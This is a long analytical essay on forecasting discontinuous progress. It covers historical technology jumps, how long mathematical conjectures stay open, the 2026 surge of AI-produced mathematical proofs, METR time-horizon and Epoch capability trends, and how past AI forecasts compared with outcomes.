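Large robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. This is a poor estimate of the chance that a typical trend will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes starting with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have changed abruptly, then choosing measures that seemed likely to show it. AI Impacts calls the results a loose upper bound, although it did not search the whole history of every trend and may have missed some jumps.

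The frequency per year is more useful. AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per trend per thousand years, which implies about a 2% chance of one during a twenty-year forecast. But that average includes many centuries when little happened, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the risk for a modern trend could be several times higher. It could also be lower if the way the trends were selected greatly inflated the average. Any figure much more precise than "a few percent" would be hard to defend.

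Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look larger when the earlier trend was slow. Nuclear weapons improved on the best earlier explosives by a factor of about 2,250, or 11 doublings. In a field that doubles every two years, the same improvement would equal only 22 years of progress and would count as moderate. The result also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one that also fits the data.

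Only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, clearly depended on a surprising discovery about nature. Djoser's pyramid, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and, to some extent, the bridge were built because somebody wanted something unusually large and could pay for it. The sample is better evidence about sudden changes in measured trends than about discrete breakthroughs.

The number of jumps also depends heavily on what people measure. AI Impacts (2015) separates features of products, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six in main performance averaged 0.3, none of them large. One explanation is that people work hard on what they care about most and find many small improvements. With only six performance trends, the difference is suggestive at best.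 Overall, large robust jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in the trends studied, so most progress came in other ways, even though the sample favoured jumps.

### Forerunners and simultaneous discoveries

While working on these cases, Korzekwa noticed that famous advances usually follow less famous ones. Explosively driven flashes produced very intense light nearly two decades before the laser. Penicillin came after another drug that doctors called a "magic bullet" because it treated syphilis far better than anything before it. He also found that first versions tend to be nearly useless and then improve quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took most of a day to send a short message and failed within weeks. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception, because secrecy, wartime urgency and scarce fissile material pushed the designers to produce a practical weapon at the first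 attempt.

Korzekwa thinks there is about an even chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong. Progress accelerated in so many fields between 1700 and 1950 that almost any advance would have followed some recent improvement. A forerunner may also be no help in predicting the advance that follows. Chemists made a better conventional explosive a few years before the atomic bomb, but nobody could have inferred fission from it. To know whether forerunners are useful warnings, we would need to count how often similar advances led to nothing, and a collection of famous successes leaves those cases out.

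Cases in which several people independently made the same discovery are a better reason to think that breakthroughs are less random than they look. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the necessary ideas and tools exist. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), where he wrote that he thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries have only one known discoverer because rivals stopped work when they heard the news.

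The chain reaction fits this argument well. Ord counts only two people who thought of it before fission became public, Szilard in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. After the news was published, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. The rate of discovery rose from one every few years to three in about a week, so if any one of them had missed it, the delay would have been trivial.

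But multiple discoveries would also be common if researchers chose their problems by chance, as the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963. If a thousand researchers each picked one of a thousand possible discoveries at random, about 184 discoveries would have two discoverers and 61 would have three, a ratio of three to one. The ratio in Merton's collection was similar, with 179 cases of two discoverers and 51 of three. In Price's example, nobody would make about 368 of the discoveries, although all of them were ready to be made. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out these missed ones, and critics add that many of the listed pairs were not really the same discovery.

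The physicists of 1939 were also all responding to the same news. Their speed shows that a chain reaction was easy to think of once fission was known, but it doesn't show that fission was bound to be discovered in 1938. Physicists had been running the necessary experiments since 1934, and Noddack had already published the right explanation.

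## Open mathematical problems before and after AI

Fermi's team could measure how far their uranium fell short of a chain reaction, but mathematicians usually can't measure how close they are to a proof. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. It can stay open for centuries until somebody finds an argument that settles it. This makes mathematics a clear example of a field that depends on discrete breakthroughs.

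### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, settled. It updated the list in 2020. Counting only the settled conjectures would make the waits look too short, so Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each age, this method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age stayed open until the next. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the estimated fraction still open at that age. A conjecture that is 40 years old and still open is included only in the calculations for its first 40 years.

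The results closely fit a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, and the average wait is about 170 years. For a new conjecture, the central 90% range for the wait is about 9 to 500 years.

The apparently constant hazard is a little surprising. If some conjectures are much easier than others, the easy ones should be solved first, and the chance of a solution per year should fall with a conjecture's age, as it did in Yin and Wang's data. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have offset this. The sample may also be biased. Bergal points out that people may forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make the waits look too short. But some conjectures may be famous because they are hard, which would make the waits look too long.

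METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *How much has discovery accelerated?* in August 2026. The note gives the solution records for several well-known lists of mathematical problems. The table compares four of these records with those expected from a 117-year half-life. It omits nine entries from Hilbert's list that METR considers disputed, partial or vague.

| List | Problems | Solved by the end of 2025 | Predicted |
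|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert, 1900 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| Stephen Smale, 1998 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben Green, 2018 | 101 | 13 | 4 |

The predictions are close for the three most famous lists, although Wikipedia's conjectures probably include many of the same problems. Green's is a working list for specialists, who solved its problems about three times as fast as predicted. Problems on the famous lists are solved so rarely that the lists are almost useless for detecting a recent change in the pace of mathematics. The last dated solution on Hilbert's list came in 1998.

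### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Partial progress on some open problems can be measured with a number, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. One such problem is how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes the work eight times as large. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can achieve for large n, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

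Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A computer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat each block as a single number, and apply the same method within the blocks. Doubling the matrix's width then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8074.

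By 1990 the record was 2.3755, and progress then nearly stopped. METR counts six improvements after 2010, which together lowered the record from 2.3737 to 2.371339 by 2024. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and "extremely difficult to obtain".

A forecaster who extended the trend from 1990 to 2024 would have expected the exponent to fall by about 0.00012 a year, reaching 2.3711 in 2026. This forecast was very accurate for most of 2026, because a small improvement brought the record to 2.371177. By 2015 researchers had proved that broad generalisations of the technique behind the records couldn't lower the record below about 2.31. So a forecaster could know that a large improvement needed a new idea, but not when someone would have one.

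In late September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model lowered the record for the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258, and in early October it lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) gives this chronology in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. At the 1990–2024 rate, the fall to 2.25 would have taken about 990 years, which makes it larger than six of the ten large discontinuities that AI Impacts found. A trend line drawn from 1969 would have reached 2.25 in about 2039. That is much closer, but only by luck, because progress had obviously slowed long before 2026.

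Many experts made a different mistake and expected the answer to be 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in that value, although he knew of no strong argument for it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was most surprised that an AI could prove any limit above 2. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science. P ≠ NP implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

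Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a simpler proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, which helps explain why the record fell so far so quickly. The central trick, which builds on one from OpenAI's proof, recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, by fitting an extra product into a gap that the others leave empty. The multiplications involve slightly longer polynomials, so there is a cost to set against the gain. For any whole number c of at least 2, repeating the trick gives exponents as close as one likes to

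(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is 10, the expression is about 2.367, which already beats every record before September. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4. A single idea produced the entire improvement, without the long series of refinements that earlier records had needed. The method doesn't make real computers faster, because it would save work only on enormous matrices.

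### What a flat record can reveal

METR had listed the exponent under "no acceleration" only weeks before it fell. In its note, METR compared three kinds of discovery and looked for a change in the rate of discovery after January 2026, when the effects of AI might have become visible.

Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers might exploit, increased sharply in 2026. The file-transfer tool cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August, and the Firefox browser from 210 to 342. But some of this increase may reflect more spending on the search for vulnerabilities. The number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all reported vulnerabilities.

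In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. New papers in combinatorics nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, although a paper is not necessarily a discovery. AI helped settle three problems from well-known lists of open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list. Solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also surged, but the dates are unreliable, and METR could not explain why the increase began in 2024.

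None of the seven series on optimisation showed a clear change. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by around 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. METR warned that AI companies might be making discoveries without publishing them, and that mistakes probably remained in the data because AI agents had collected it.

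The flat exponent was very weak evidence that nothing had changed. If large improvements normally came once every 30 years, the chance of seeing none in the first seven months of 2026 would be 98%. If AI had made them ten times as likely, it would still be 82%. Seven months without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an increase of more than about 150-fold. Firefox averaged 17 or 18 reported vulnerabilities a month in 2025, so even a doubling of that rate would be fairly obvious within a month or two.

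METR labeled Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize Problems "too sparse" to interpret, and the exponent belonged in the same category. A large collection of problems can give forecasters early warning of a change in the hazard rate, because some will be solved soon after the change even if the famous ones aren't. The Erdős problems were the best such collection, and they showed a surge in solutions, though the dates were unreliable.

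### The proofs of 2026

By April 2026, Scientific American had published an article that judged AI "still nowhere near" solving major open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its unreleased model Astra (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The pace then increased again. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. This settled the prize problem after roughly 90 years. On 6 October the company released 372 groups of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that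 his wife had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

Later in October, OpenAI's model proved the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. It also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. In November, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. On 23 November, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give limits of different strength. The next day, OpenAI released its result on the exponent and another that almost exactly determines how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, a basic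 tool of signal processing.

Few forecasters expected major results from AI so soon. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 13%, and by April 2026 they had raised it to 29%. The market was very small, and events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight, so the outcome doesn't show that the traders were badly calibrated. They raised their estimate before the major results arrived, while extrapolating from the past rate of solutions to problems on the famous lists would not have produced that increase.

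A much older forecast was right but very imprecise. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would completely transform pure mathematics "during the next century".

### Why the results came in a cluster

If these problems were independent and their hazard rates had stayed at 0.6% a year, so many solutions would almost never arrive in one autumn. The obvious explanation is a common cause. OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year, and the important results began only when it switched to a model that was better at predicting text. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's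 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A tool that is this general and needs so little computing raises the hazard rate of thousands of problems at once.

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, each with a 0.6% chance of being solved per year. Mathematicians will solve about six a year, give or take two or three. Then suppose a new tool makes every problem's hazard rate 50 times as high. The expected number solved in the first year is about 259, with a standard deviation of 14, so the uncertainty in the total falls from about 40% to about 5%. The date of any one solution is still very uncertain, with a 90% range from two months to ten years.

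The number of solutions is predictable only once the tool exists and somebody has measured how strong it is. Before that, a forecaster might think the tool has a 10% chance of arriving by the start of next year. The expected total is then about 31 solutions, but the real total will be close to 6 if the tool doesn't arrive and 259 if it does. Having more problems doesn't average this uncertainty away, because they all depend on the same event.

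The tool's strength may keep changing after it arrives. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, a forecast METR quotes as an extreme view. He was right that a surge was coming, but his number looks far too high, since OpenAI's October release covered 372 groups of results.

Results can also cluster through compounding feedback, where each result helps with the next. Quanta Magazine describes an AI result whose techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. The proof that ω can't be below 9/4 relies on companion papers that OpenAI released on the same day. But feedback probably explains little of the October release, since a single agent working from one prompt would have had little chance to build on the other results.

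Human mathematicians may also find it hard to build on these proofs. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. A proof that only AI systems can follow could still speed up later AI work, but it would do little for researchers who work without AI.

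### Whether the supply of suitable problems runs out

Alternatively, the surge may fade once AI has solved the problems that happen to suit it. The bursts of easy refinements that Yin and Wang described ended in a similar way.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on about 9% of them. Running the same model again on the remaining problems would help show whether all the problems had the same chance of a result or some suited the model much better than others. If every problem had the same 9% chance, a second attempt would produce about 337 more results. If the model instead had a 90% chance on each of 400 problems and a 0.3% chance on each of the rest, it would also get about 370 results the first time, but only about 47 the second time.

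OpenAI could probably settle much of this question with data it already has. But the company has not said which problems the model could not solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes.

The Navier–Stokes problem somewhat supports the idea that AI first solved the problems that were most ready to be solved. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on it with the help of AI for almost a year when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September and tried all the open Millennium problems, but Navier–Stokes was the only one it announced as solved a week later. That attempt also cost far more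 than the October results. It used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine, and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

The later results are evidence against a quick decline. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the October release included results on 90 of a list of 500 top open problems. That is 18%, about twice the overall success rate. If AI could solve only unusually easy problems, it should have done worse on the most prominent ones. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose which problems to try and some of its results are partial. The results on the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the lower limit on ω, which few people would have called easy problems, all came after October.

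Both explanations may be partly right. Any one model probably runs out of problems that suit it, but the next model can solve some of the rest. The number of solutions would then depend on how quickly AI systems improve, which has to be forecast separately. The cost of each result should rise as the suitable problems run out, so rising costs might give some warning of a slowdown.

Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He may well be right, but recent success rates can't be used to predict when it will come. A model that solves 18% of prominent problems could still fail on this one for many years, and nobody has measured how close a proof is.

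## AI capability trends and how forecasts of them have fared

Researchers have measured the general ability of AI systems for years, but they can't measure how close anyone is to proving P ≠ NP. AI ability has improved steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend, and several of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### Why AI looked forecastable

Until 2024, confidence in AI forecasts rested mainly on two regularities. One was the growth of computing power. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found that developers had kept up that pace since 2010. The other was a set of formulas called scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language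 Models*, estimated one such law as

L = L₀ + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Halving the other two terms takes about 8 times as many adjustable values and 12 times as much text. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so it has to rise about 90-fold, which takes three years at the growth rate that Sevilla and Roldán found.

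According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used the formula to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But forecasting a model's loss is not the same as forecasting what it can do. The same report describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Neither the scaling law nor the growth of its input requires feedback. The law relates an input to an output, and the input grew because companies kept spending more, much as they did in the chip industry.

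### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI capability directly. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. For most tasks, the length is the average time skilled contractors took when they succeeded.

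Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted the results with a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 36% of four-hour tasks and 12% of twenty-hour tasks.

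A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is a little over two hours, always completed about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third.

The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it put the doubling time at about seven months. A later revision of the paper gives 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI would reach tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

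METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from the choice of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The table extends three trends from that revision. Each starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

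| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 120 hours | February 2027 |

The forecaster's choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months, although all three trends fit an exponential to the same series.

Meanwhile, the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the range ran from 5 hours to 66. At the post-2023 rate, that range covers about 16 months of progress. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, researchers have few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that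 adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays contractors at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few programmers can take a month off to do it. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

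METR responded with new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The evaluations included much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

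### Objections to the time horizon

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that it is a basic mistake to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Some tasks, such as simple spatial puzzles, are quick for people and hard for AI, and others are the reverse. METR can reply that across its own tasks, human time predicts the average success rate of AI models quite well.

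However, the difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise evenly with the time they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated the shape of this relationship from data and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a time horizon of three minutes to one of thirty with much less improvement than it needed to go from thirty minutes to five hours.

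Fithian found that some doublings of the horizon are harder than others, which could have created a false acceleration while models were passing through the easy stretch. But in METR's revised estimates, growth was faster in the harder stretch. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every six months. From there to Opus 4.5, it doubled about every four months, even though each doubling was harder. The individual estimates are noisy, but accounting for the uneven difficulty makes the recent acceleration look more real.

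Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. This is a fair criticism of how people read the chart, but it matters less for the trend, because the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculates that at a seven-month doubling time, AI can do a task with 80% reliability about 14 months after it can do it with 50% reliability.

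Other critics doubt METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample. Kwa and colleagues found that the choice of people matters a lot. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer about one.

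If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every estimate changes by that factor but the growth rate stays the same. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months of progress at the original rate. That is a large error for a forecast for 2027, but a modest one for a forecast that already spans three years.

The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and a computer can mark them. Witkin adds that they don't involve working with anyone else and that mistakes are rarely penalized. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at tasks such as driving and operating a computer, and reports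 similar exponential trends there, although the time horizons themselves differed widely between domains.

More recent evidence comes from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Extrapolated METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizon between June and October 2026, so the gap is widening.

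Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible as written, AI would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. This would more than halve its 80% horizon, even though its ability hadn't changed. Naam adjusts for such tasks, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at the same low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to do much worse on messy work, and their reliable performance probably improves more slowly there, but these figures don't support the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks.

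### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

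It is easy to find a bend in past data, because a curve that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves by hindcasting. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured the curve's error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

The candidate trends included a single straight line, a line with one break, and a hyperbolic curve. Another used separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. For METR's series, the researchers used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth in the horizon.

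Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line best predicted its scores. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis that converts the scores into human working time, also found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. Developers had trained models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but had not concentrated on problems like WeirdML's. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed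 a change in the trend.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the test could not show whether AI has moved to a steeper line or onto a curve that keeps getting steeper. The difference hardly affects a six-month forecast, but it affects a five-year forecast more than anything else does.

The ECI has since risen even faster. The best score was 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the trend since September 2024 would have given a forecast of about 169 by then, and would have predicted 174 a little over three months too late. At the slower rate from before 2024, the best score would have been 162, and would not have reached 174 until 2028. These comparisons are approximate because scores can shift when new benchmarks are added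 to the scale.

### A breakthrough that changed the slope

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It scored 135 on the ECI, about three points above the previous best. At the earlier rate of roughly eight points a year, that gain equals a little over four months of progress. This is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, even though the arrival of reasoning models looks like a discrete breakthrough in a field that was already improving steadily.

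The larger effect was on the growth rate, which nearly doubled, adding about seven points a year. After two years, the faster growth had added almost five times as much as the initial jump. Someone searching for sudden jumps would miss a discovery of this kind, and so would a forecaster looking at the chart in the autumn of 2024.

It is less clear that there was a single discovery. Epoch AI's researchers point out that several things changed within a few months: models used more computation while answering, wrote out their reasoning, and were trained with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. None of these ideas was new in 2024. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, which suggests that another developer would soon have released one if OpenAI had not.

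The approach also depended on earlier progress, because reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes succeeds by itself. A forecaster could perhaps have expected something like it once base models were good enough. But I know of no trend in 2023 that would have predicted the date or size of the effect. In the best-performing pair of lines, the second line can't be drawn until at least a few reasoning models exist.

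The faster growth may not last. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of building a model, so companies could increase spending on it much faster than their total spending. Once it makes up a large share of the cost, that spending can grow only as fast as the total budget. So far, other gains, possibly including AI's own contribution to research, have more than made up for any such slowdown.

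### The forecasts against the outcomes

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting tournament about AI benchmarks, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, which asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later scored their answers. In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) checked those forecasts that August.

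The table compares these forecasts with simple trend extrapolation. The two time-horizon rows start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025. One uses METR's seven-month doubling time, and the other uses the four-month doubling time that METR already suspected in 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH benchmark, mid-2022 | 13% | 50% | far too low |
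| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2% chance (superforecasters), 9% (experts) | happened in July 2025 | too pessimistic |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | too high |
| Time horizon, February 2026, seven-month trend | 3 hours | 12 hours | 13 months late |
| Time horizon, February 2026, four-month trend | 7 hours | 12 hours | 3 months late |
| Best ECI score, November 2026, trend since September 2024 | 169 | 174 | 3 months late |

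Forecasters usually underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts. The same was true of three other benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, including one on MATH. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

Older surveys of AI researchers have a more mixed record. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 of them for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers underestimated how quickly AI would learn from text. Their median forecast for AI writing a high-school essay was 2026, a few years too late. Their median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, was about 2050, yet AI settled a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. But they overestimated how quickly AI would learn to handle objects, expecting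 a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant does by about 2022.

Some forecasts based on the trend itself also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise by about 21 points in its first few months, but they rose by about 11. One commenter noted that its steepest line had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early.

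Simple extrapolation has beaten most expert forecasts in this record, provided the forecaster used the recent trend. A forecast made a year ahead using the long-run trend was more than a year late. Preferring the long-run trend was reasonable in 2025, because it rested on six years of data and the recent trend on a handful of models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, shows how hard this choice is even for a specialist. In January 2026 the researcher calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the researcher concluded that the forecast was too low.

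Nobody can score that forecast properly, because METR's original tasks can't measure a horizon of 24 hours. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but Todd inferred it from a capability index. Once models can solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, forecasters can no longer use it to track the trend or check their predictions.

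The same specialists underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times.

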